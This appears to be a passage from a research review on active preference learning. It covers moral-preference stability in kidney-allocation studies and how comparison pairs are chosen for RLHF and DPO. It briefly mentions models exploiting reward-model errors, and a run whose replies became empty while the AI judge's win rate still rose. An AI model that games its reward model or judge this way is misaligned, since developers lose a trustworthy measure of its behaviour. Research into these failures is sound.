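All these methods assume that people would answer the same question the same way on another day, apart from occasional mistakes. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) by asking people which of two fictional patients should get a kidney. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Six comparisons came up in every session, with the patients and features in a different order. The analysis covers 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

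People departed from their own usual choice about 10–18% of the time on the controversial comparisons and 1% of the time or less on the easy ones. If someone departs from their usual choice 14% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will conflict 24% of the time. Only five of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six comparisons.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of inconsistent answers. On the controversial comparisons in the second study, people took longer on average when they went against their usual choice (11 to 14 seconds) than when they did not (9 to 10 seconds). The number of features that differed between the patients does not explain the inconsistency either, since people were 99% consistent on one easy comparison where all five differed. On controversial comparisons, people were less consistent when their estimated utilities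 for the two patients were closer.

Boerstler and colleagues point out that this makes a decision boundary harder to learn, because the hard cases are the most informative about it but get the least stable answers. Bradley–Terry response noise would produce this pattern even if people's views never changed. To look for changes in the views themselves, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session. In the second study, models of the same person on different days agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Models of a simulated participant who always followed the same rules agreed on 89%, so having only 60 answers per session explains part of the disagreement. The rest could come from changing views or from response noise, which the simulation did not include.

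### When preferences change partway through

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated how such instability would affect active learning. Most of their simulated people had a linear utility function, with random weights between −1 and 1 on 3 to 15 features, and answered 5 to 50 comparisons. One learner asked random questions, one asked about the pair nearest the estimated decision boundary, and one used BALD. At each step, the two active learners chose from 1,000 newly generated pairs. All three fitted the same kind of linear classifier to the answers, so only their questions differed. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out comparisons and averaged it over 50 simulated people in each setting.

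When preferences were stable, answers had no noise and the linear model was correct, both active learners beat random questioning in every case. The researchers then made people change their preferences after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some went from using all the features to using only one, some did the reverse, and some switched to entirely new random weights.

With five features, BALD often recovered well after preferences changed. When people dropped all but their most important feature after ten questions, BALD was ahead of random questions again within another ten, while the boundary rule took longer. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active learners were often no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the run. They did worst when the weights were entirely new. Milder changes did little harm, and both active learners stayed ahead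 of random questions when people went from ten features to their four most important ones.

Keswani and colleagues attribute the slow recovery to active learners using old answers to choose new questions. Suppose a participant at first cares only about the years of life a patient would gain, so the learner becomes confident that the number of children has no weight. If the participant later starts to care about children, BALD rarely asks about them because the learner is already confident that they don't matter, while random questions keep providing evidence of the change.

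Old answers to near-tie questions also go out of date quickly. If feature differences are spread evenly in all directions and the new weights point 30 degrees away from the old ones, about one in six random comparisons would get a different answer, compared with almost half of the near ties under the old weights. A learner that fits old and new answers together then has many wrong answers close to the boundary it is trying to find. This matters less when the change is small, because the old and new weights still give the same answer for most choices.

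### Wrong models and noisy answers

The linear model may also be wrong from the start. Someone might use a rule such as "patients under 50 first", which a decision tree represents better than a weighted sum. When simulated people used small decision trees and the learners fitted linear models, BALD had a marginal advantage after 30 questions if there were many features. With few features, both active learners did about as well as random questions or worse. Active learning still helped when the importance of one feature depended on another, provided there were few such interactions. Its lead shrank as people relied on more features that were hidden from the learner. In all these cases, the learner chooses the questions that best distinguish between linear models, none of which is right.

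Some moral views can't be learned from comparisons of individual patients. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a rule that does not impose harm disproportionately on protected groups. For this person, whether one patient should come before another depends on what happens to everyone else. Flanigan and Si prove that individual comparisons can't reveal the most extreme preferences of this kind, even if the learner knows they may exist. Johnston's and Zilberstein's questions partly avoid this problem because they describe outcomes for whole groups.

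Keswani and colleagues also simulated two kinds of noise. The first is ordinary response noise, a random error added to the utility difference before each answer. BALD still outperformed random questions even when this noise was large, but the boundary rule lost its advantage. This fits the earlier finding that choosing by closeness alone can select pairs too similar to be informative.

The second kind, preference noise, gives the person slightly different weights for each question. With this noise, neither active learner did better than random questions in most settings. One likely reason is that an active learner can no longer reduce the effect of noise by choosing options that differ more. Doubling every difference between two patients doubles the utility difference, but with preference noise it also doubles the error, which would stay the same size with ordinary response noise.

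The two sets of results are hard to compare directly because the same noise setting σ adds different amounts of randomness in each. If feature values are uniform from 1 to 10, preference noise adds about four times as much randomness to a typical utility difference as response noise with the same σ. It is therefore unsurprising that all three learners did badly when σ for preference noise was above 1.

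The simulations also left out ways of handling these problems. They weighted every answer equally, however old, and used BALD only to choose questions, not to fit the final model. A learner designed to expect change might do better.

### What kinds of change real people show

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study of kidney decisions with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons of patients described by eight features, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answers to the repeated comparisons 6–20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs.

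The people who answered the repeated comparisons more consistently, about half the sample, tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. This resembles the milder simulated changes, from which active learning recovered. Of the others, 55 had fairly stable models, while 153 gave features very different weights from one session to the next. A standard preference model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for these 153 people than for those with both consistent answers and stable models. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because nobody can reliably predict inconsistent answers.

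The sessions were spread over up to two weeks. A learner that asks 40 questions in one sitting is less likely to encounter changes in a person's preferences, but its model may go out of date afterwards. For the least stable group, models trained on one session generally made more errors as the person answered more questions in later sessions.

Deciding which changes a model should follow is also hard. People who use fewer features in later sessions may have worked out what matters to them, which would make their later answers a better guide, or they may be tired, in which case their earlier answers would be better. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone aren't enough to decide which answers to follow, because they don't show why people changed their minds.

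### When questions shape the answers

The questions may also influence people's views. Someone who has never thought about allocating kidneys may form an opinion while answering, and the first few cases may affect which opinion they form. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in PRISM, a dataset of feedback on chatbots, where a person gave different scores to the same content. It classifies 57% of these cases as non-attitudes, meaning the content gave the person no plausible basis for a stable preference. For example, someone scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 32%, people seemed to have constructed their preferences on the spot.

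Active learning could make this problem harder to detect. When everyone sees the same questions, any influence the questions have is similar for everyone. An active learner uses each answer to choose the next question, so two people who start with the same views could differ on one answer by chance, see different cases and end up disagreeing. The learner might then predict both people's answers well at the end of the session, even though its questions helped create the disagreement.

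There is little direct evidence on how large this effect is. Johnston and colleagues found no significant difference in final choices between people who saw the robust questions first and those who saw the random ones first. But each set had only ten questions, and a study of 193 people could miss a small effect.

Repeating questions helps separate changing views from noise. If mistakes are independent, two answers to the same question will differ equally often whether the repeat comes ten minutes or ten days later. If answers differ more often across days than within a session, the person's views have probably changed. The repeats should include some early questions and some random ones, because repeating only near ties would make people look less stable than they are.

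If views do change, the learner can give old answers less weight. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring some of the first answers or weighting each answer in inverse proportion to its age. The second option can discard a lot of information. If the newest of 50 answers has a weight of 1, the one before it ½ and the oldest 1/50, the total weight is only about 4.5. Halving the weight every 20 answers discards less, giving the same 50 answers a total weight of about 24. Giving old answers less weight makes the learner's estimates worse if the later answers are less careful.

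A richer model can represent more kinds of moral reasoning but needs more answers. With eight features, a linear model has eight weights, and allowing every pair of features to interact adds 28 more. Keswani and colleagues suggest including interactions by default and penalising their weights, so they stay near zero unless the answers support them. They also suggest using BALD with linear models and decision trees together, but choosing questions efficiently for such a mixture is an open problem.

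Another approach is to ask people for their reasons. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers asked which patient features should count, then built a comparison from two features the participant had named, one favouring each patient. This reduces the risk of leaving out a feature that matters. Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly about their priorities and using the answers to interpret their choices. They would also let people report being torn between two priorities, which is different from not caring. In their simulations with Bayesian active learning, reports of indecision greatly reduced the number of questions needed.

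However, knowing people's reasons does not automatically improve predictions of their choices. Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models 13 participants' answers and written explanations, then asked the models to predict the participants' other choices. The best language model was right 79.2% of the time, while the linear utility functions, which used only the choices, were right 82.3% of the time, a difference of four answers out of 130.

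## Choosing comparisons to train language models

Developers of chatbots collect thousands of comparisons, and each one can take minutes to read, so choosing them well could save a lot of work. But results published in 2026 range from a more than tenfold reduction in labels to no gain over random pairs. In one large experiment, choosing comparisons by their uncertainty even produced a worse chatbot than choosing at random. The results conflict partly because some comparisons are used to train a reward model and others to train the chatbot itself.

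### From comparisons to a chatbot

A language model gives a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons to make good replies more probable. It usually has four steps:

1. Train the language model to imitate example replies.
2. Have it write two replies to each prompt, and ask annotators which is better.
3. Fit a reward model to their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula.
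4. Adjust the language model so that its replies score highly under the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the model of step 1.

Liu and colleagues explain that the reward model is often a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The penalty is necessary because the language model could otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the language model's probability of writing reply y, π₀(y) the same probability before training on comparisons, and τ the strength of the penalty. If u is the utility function, the best language model in step 4 is

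π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(u(y)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the utility gives

u(y) = τ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + τ log Z

Z is a sum over all possible replies, so it is very hard to compute. But it is the same for both replies to a prompt and cancels out of their utility difference. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]))

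The language model can compute every probability on the right-hand side. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore adjusts the language model itself until this formula predicts the annotators' choices. The quantity τ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) acts as an implicit utility. If τ is 0.1 and training has made reply A 100 times as likely as before and reply B a hundredth as likely, the formula predicts that an annotator will choose A 72% of the time. A 200-word reply becomes 100 times as likely if the probability of each word rises by only about 2.3%.

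During training, each comparison raises the preferred reply's probability and lowers the other reply's. The strength of this push is proportional to the probability the formula gave to the wrong order. That probability is 0.5 at a tie, 0.05 if the model already rates the preferred reply 3 units of utility above the other, and 0.95 if it rates it 3 units below.

DPO changes what makes a good query. In RLHF, the answer to a query improves the reward model, and the developer can then train the language model on any replies the reward model can score. In DPO, the language model learns to write the two replies in the query itself more or less often, so a pair can be informative to ask about but poor for training.

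### Choosing video clips in 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons to train neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Annotators watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

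The researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. This is the variance approximation to BALD, with a very small sample of models.

To test the rule, they replaced it with random choice, using 700 artificial answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The results were mixed, and on some tasks choosing by variance made performance worse. A program answered every question correctly, so response noise can't be the reason. The small ensemble is a more likely cause, because with three models the typical error in an estimated variance is about as large as the variance itself.

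The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When the researchers asked all of them at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the task. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting comparisons during training lets annotators see what the system currently does, including its new mistakes.

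Choosing comparisons better would also have saved little money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25. Long chatbot replies take much longer to compare than two-second clips, so a good selection rule is worth more today.

### Sixteen replies and a hundred reward models

Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* reports the largest saving. The researchers trained Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters, on prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other topics. They compared four methods:

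| Method | When the language model changes | Which two replies the rater compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all the labels are in | Two random replies from the starting model |
| Periodic | Every 25,600 labels | Two random replies from the latest model |
| Online | Every 64 labels | Two chosen at random from 16 by the current model |
| Online with chosen pairs | Every 64 labels | The pair among those 16 with the most disagreement |

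The last method adds 100 small networks to the reward model as an epistemic neural network and measures disagreement by the variance of the predicted choice across them.

One prompt asked whether a comment about getting water from vegetables was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral". The answers in the first pair mean the same thing, so they are close to a tie under any sensible utility function, and the rater's choice between them would reveal almost nothing about which sentiment is right.

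With fewer than 20,000 labels, the last method matched offline training with 200,000. Choosing the pairs accounts for only part of this more than tenfold reduction because, unlike offline training, the method also updates the language model continually, uses replies from the improving model, and adds a small positive constant to each training signal. Without that constant, performance in online training eventually collapsed.

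The last two methods both draw 16 replies and update after every 64 labels, so comparing them isolates the effect of choosing the pairs. Their reward models differ slightly, but the researchers found that giving the other methods a similar, more complex final layer didn't improve them. The learning curves show a further gain from this choice. But the tenfold figure comes from comparing the complete method with offline training, so it can't be credited to disagreement alone.

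The paper also projects that one million labels with the new method would match a billion offline labels, a thousandfold reduction. This projection extrapolates from fitted curves, because the experiments had only 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each. It also assumes that the advantage keeps growing. As the new method's labels increase 50-fold, from 20,000 to one million, the offline labels needed to match it increase 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion. A small error in the slope of either curve would greatly change the result.

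A simulator answered the questions in place of people. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, scored both replies, and the program picked one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. The same simulator then measured how often the trained model's replies beat the original model's. This is a fair way to compare learning methods, because Gemma is too small to copy the simulator exactly. But the simulator's answers don't vary with fatigue or changing views, as a person's can, and its errors follow the answer model that the learner assumes.

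### Selection rules on the same prompts

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs of replies. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families each wrote a reply. An epistemic neural network estimated each reply's utility, with a confidence interval, and a selection rule picked two replies. A large language model then scored both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the reply with the higher average became the preferred one. After every batch, the researchers retrained the network on all the labels so far.

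They used each finished dataset to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, to train a new reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model for seven of the rules. The fine-tuning score averages four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and the quality of open-ended replies. The reward-modelling score comes from RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model scores the better reply higher.

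| Rule | How it picks the two replies | Gain in fine-tuning | Gain in reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | Widest range of plausible choice probabilities | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | The best reply in each of two draws from the posterior | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) | The best reply in one draw and the worst in another | 0.127 | 0.312 |
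| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible utility difference | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst after scoring all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | A large and a small model's replies, without a judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Because results vary between runs, Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as significant only if it is at least 0.008 in fine-tuning or 0.02 in reward modelling. By this standard, InfoMax is significantly worse than random choice for fine-tuning. For reward modelling, InfoMax is 0.019 ahead of random choice and 0.015 behind DRTS, so neither difference is significant. DeltaUCB is significantly better than both InfoMax and random choice at both tasks.

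Among pairs whose utilities are equally uncertain, InfoMax picks the one closest to a tie, because that pair has the widest range of plausible choice probabilities. Suppose the confidence interval for each reply's utility extends 0.5 on either side of the estimate. If the estimates are equal, the probability of choosing the first reply could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If the first reply's estimate is higher by 3, the range is only 88% to 98%.

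DeltaUCB in effect adds the estimated utility difference to the half-width of its confidence interval, whereas Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts the difference from the half-width. In the earlier example with hotels, films and restaurants, Zhao and Jun's rule chose the restaurants, but DeltaUCB would choose the hotels, with a score of 5, even though the answer is already clear. It favours such pairs because Melikidze and colleagues want pairs that make good training data.

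Language models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than those fine-tuned on 60,000 random comparisons. More than half of DRTS's lead over random choice came from AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark of open-ended replies, but DRTS was also significantly ahead on the other three benchmarks. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 chosen comparisons to match those trained on a full dataset collected without active selection.

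The ranking also depends on the training method. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, two related methods, random choice did much better than with DPO, although it needed a large dataset. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best. DeltaQwen, which always pairs the same two models, fell far behind. Its weak reward-modelling score also suggests that a large difference in quality isn't enough if the pairs lack variety.

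### Clear pairs and close pairs

In other experiments, too, DPO worked better on pairs with a clear winner. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided pairs of AI-scored replies from the UltraFeedback dataset into three groups by the difference between their scores. They trained a language model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. The group with the largest differences produced the best model, and the group with the smallest differences produced the worst.

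A likely reason is that DPO controls only the relative probability of the two replies. Suppose training halves the probability of the preferred reply and cuts the probability of the other to a tenth. This lowers the DPO loss, because the ratio of the first probability to the second is now five times as large, but the language model has become less likely to write either reply. The lost probability goes to other texts, which may be worse than both. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. The risk is higher when the two replies are nearly identical, because lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other.

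Close pairs were still useful when Pang and colleagues trained on them differently. They used DPO on pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.5 and trained the model to imitate the preferred reply in the remaining 7,387. This worked better than using DPO on every pair. The preferred reply in a close pair can be a good example even if the comparison provides little guidance.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports experiments that chose pairs of replies by their position in the distribution of rewards for each prompt. Pairing a reply two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it usually worked better than pairing the best reply with the worst. Pairing two good replies, one and two standard deviations above the mean, was much less effective, although no type of pair made the model worse than it had been before DPO. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) gives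 a theoretical argument that a wide gap between the two replies also makes DPO converge faster.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, seem to find the opposite. Their method, which keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps, outperformed five other selection methods for both DPO and reward models. It also worked better than using the full dataset in more than two-thirds of cases.

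But their gap is the implicit utility of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one, and it can be negative. A pair with a gap of −5 is therefore selected before an exact tie. If the scoring model disagrees with at least 10% of the labels, it disagrees with the label on every selected pair. DPO also gives the most weight to these pairs. The method is useful for filtering an existing dataset, but it can't choose which pairs to label, because the sign of the gap depends on the label.

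The experiments on close pairs measure closeness in different ways. Pang and colleagues used pairs that the judge scored similarly. An active learner can measure closeness only with its own predictions, so a pair can be a near-tie because the learner has not yet learned something that would be obvious to any annotator. Poor results with the judge's close pairs therefore don't show that the learner's near-ties are also poor training data.

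Mathematics problems illustrate the difference, because a solution is usually right or wrong, even when the learner is unsure which. In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested a baseline that picks the samples for which the language model's predictions have the highest entropy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model's accuracy after four rounds was 36.6% with this rule and 34.6% with random pairs. After the first round on MATH, a harder set, accuracy was slightly lower with the rule (11.2%) than with random pairs (11.4%). Entropy does not measure the gap between two replies, so these results are only indirect evidence about near-tie queries.

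InfoMax did worse than random choice for fine-tuning. A more direct explanation than noise in the answers to close pairs is that its pairs lacked the differences in quality that DPO needs. Noise doesn't fully explain the result because Melikidze and colleagues' judge always preferred the reply to which it had given the higher average score, with no added randomness. The judge may have scored some replies wrongly, but its labels were probably more consistent than those of people forced to choose between near-ties.

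### When random pairs were hard to beat

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested ways of selecting comparisons in online DPO, where the language model keeps writing new replies and learning from comparisons between them. They trained four models with up to seven billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. AI judges, from a small reward model to GPT-5, labelled the pairs and measured how often each trained model's replies beat those of its starting version. The researchers repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

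Random choice had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. For example, when GPT-5 judged a seven-billion-parameter model on general instructions, the win rate was 54.7% with random pairs and 49.0% with active selection. Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between seeds.

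Win rates can also be misleading. In one run, the language model's replies grew shorter until every sampled reply was empty, but its win rate under the judge still rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. Active selection seemed to prevent some failures. When a two-billion-parameter Gemma model learned harmlessness from a safety reward model, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with random pairs and hardly changed with actively selected pairs. But the standard deviation with random pairs was 15.9 points, so one failed run could account for most of the fall. In another setting, accuracy fell by an average of 9.4 points with active selection and rose slightly with random pairs.

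Active selection also took about 20 times as long, averaging 181 seconds per cycle of collecting labels and updating the model, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. The extra time is hard to justify when an AI judge can label more pairs in the meantime, but it matters less with human annotators. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators took seven minutes to compare two long replies, so the extra 172 seconds would be less than half of that time even if each cycle covered only one comparison.

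However, this experiment does not test BALD or near-tie queries. The selection rule first picks prompts for which the language model's replies have high entropy, then picks the pairs with the widest gap in implicit utility. High entropy means the model could write many different replies. A request for a story has high entropy even if the learner knows what kind of story people like. The second step favours pairs for which the model most confidently predicts the preferred reply, which BALD would usually avoid. The rule also uses only one model, so it can't detect disagreement. Oh and colleagues list using only one active method as a limitation.

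This rule favours wide gaps, as DRTS and DeltaUCB do, but unlike them it did not do well. One difference is that Melikidze and colleagues estimated the gap with a separate network, while Oh and colleagues measured it in the implicit utilities of the model they were training. At the start of DPO, π equals π₀, so the language model's implicit utilities are all zero and every pair gets the same weight of 0.5, however wide the separately estimated gap. A wide gap in the implicit utilities, however, means that earlier training has already pushed the two replies apart. If the model has them in the right order, another comparison has little effect, with a weight of only 0.05 at a gap of 3. This may explain why wide gaps helped in one study and not in the other, but neither study tested it.

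### Reward model or policy

The language model that comparisons ultimately improve is often called the policy, to distinguish it from the reward model. The three 2026 studies are easier to reconcile if we treat choosing queries for the reward model and choosing training pairs for the policy as separate problems. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* separates them. Its method collects a label for the pair with the most disagreement and uses it to improve the reward model. It then trains the policy partly on that pair and partly on other pairs, including clear ones that nobody has to label, made from the replies with the highest and lowest predicted reward.

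DPO has to use the same pair both to learn preferences and to train the policy, which fits InfoMax's results. InfoMax chose pairs that were poor for training the policy, but it did at least as well as random choice for reward modelling. The DeepMind researchers also tried updating the policy without a reward model, but this was not competitive with their online method. Earlier studies with recorded human choices support the same distinction between reward modelling and policy training, since BAL-PM and Zhao and Jun's rule both improved reward models.

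This explanation is incomplete, because DeltaUCB beat InfoMax for reward modelling as well. DeltaUCB does take uncertainty into account, since a pair can have a large plausible gap either because the estimated gap is large or because the estimates are uncertain. But MaxMin, which uses actual scores and no uncertainty estimate, also did well, so wide gaps do seem to help reward models, at least on this benchmark.

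### Strong models and varied replies

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models learn so much in pretraining that selecting comparisons can add little. On this view, comparisons mainly teach a style, and random pairs are varied enough for that. This could explain their own results, but selection can still help a capable pretrained model. Melikidze and colleagues also started from one, and DRTS improved it almost three times as much as random choice did.

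The variety of replies may matter more than the strength of the model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, each prompt had replies from 30 models, some much better than others, so a selection rule had very different pairs to choose from. Oh and colleagues took all their replies from the model they were training. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, no rule can find an informative pair. The DeepMind researchers also used a single model, but they drew 16 replies for each prompt and kept them varied by sampling each word from the five most likely.

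None of the three studies trained a model with more than nine billion parameters, so their models were all far smaller than the leading chatbots of late 2026. Oh and colleagues point out that selecting comparisons could have even less room to improve larger models, or that larger models could behave differently during training.

### The quality of the uncertainty estimate

Selecting comparisons by disagreement also fails if the uncertainty estimate is poor. Gleave and Irving's ensemble probably failed because its members were too similar. Zhou and Biyik still describe estimating the uncertainty of large reward models as a key challenge.

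InfoMax may have performed poorly because it calculates a confidence interval for each reply separately and then combines the two. It can therefore rate a pair as uncertain even when all the networks predict the same choice, if some score both replies higher than others do. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* avoids this by measuring the variance of the predicted choice itself. Because the two methods measure different things, InfoMax's poor result is weaker evidence against BALD than it first appears.

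In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested an uncertainty estimate more directly. They trained a preference model, which predicts the choice between two replies, on about 6,800 comparisons. They then calculated its epistemic uncertainty about each pair of replies with a method much like the last-layer Laplace approximation. When the uncertainty was above a threshold, they sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger and slower language model, and used its verdict. As a baseline, they sent the same number of pairs, chosen at random.

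On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons, the preference model alone was right 87.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 92.3%. Sending the most uncertain 24% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 90.6%, about two-thirds of the way to DeepSeek-R1's own accuracy. Sending random pairs instead raised it to only 88.2%, so the uncertainty estimate was good at finding pairs that the preference model got wrong.

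The benefit was smaller when the researchers used these verdicts to train a policy. With about 18% of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1, the policy won 29.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 28.5% when the pairs were chosen at random and 28.1% without DeepSeek-R1. The researchers did not retrain the preference model on the new verdicts, so their experiment shows that the estimate can find errors, but not that the model would learn more from labels for those pairs than from labels for random pairs.

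None of these experiments measured how much choosing questions by disagreement reduces the number of human answers needed to train a policy with a reward model. To find out, researchers could collect equal numbers of human answers to questions chosen by BALD, by a large-gap rule and at random. They would then use each set of answers both for DPO and to fit a reward model for training the policy. If BALD's questions did well only with the reward model, that would confirm that the pairs worth asking about are not always the ones to train a policy on directly.
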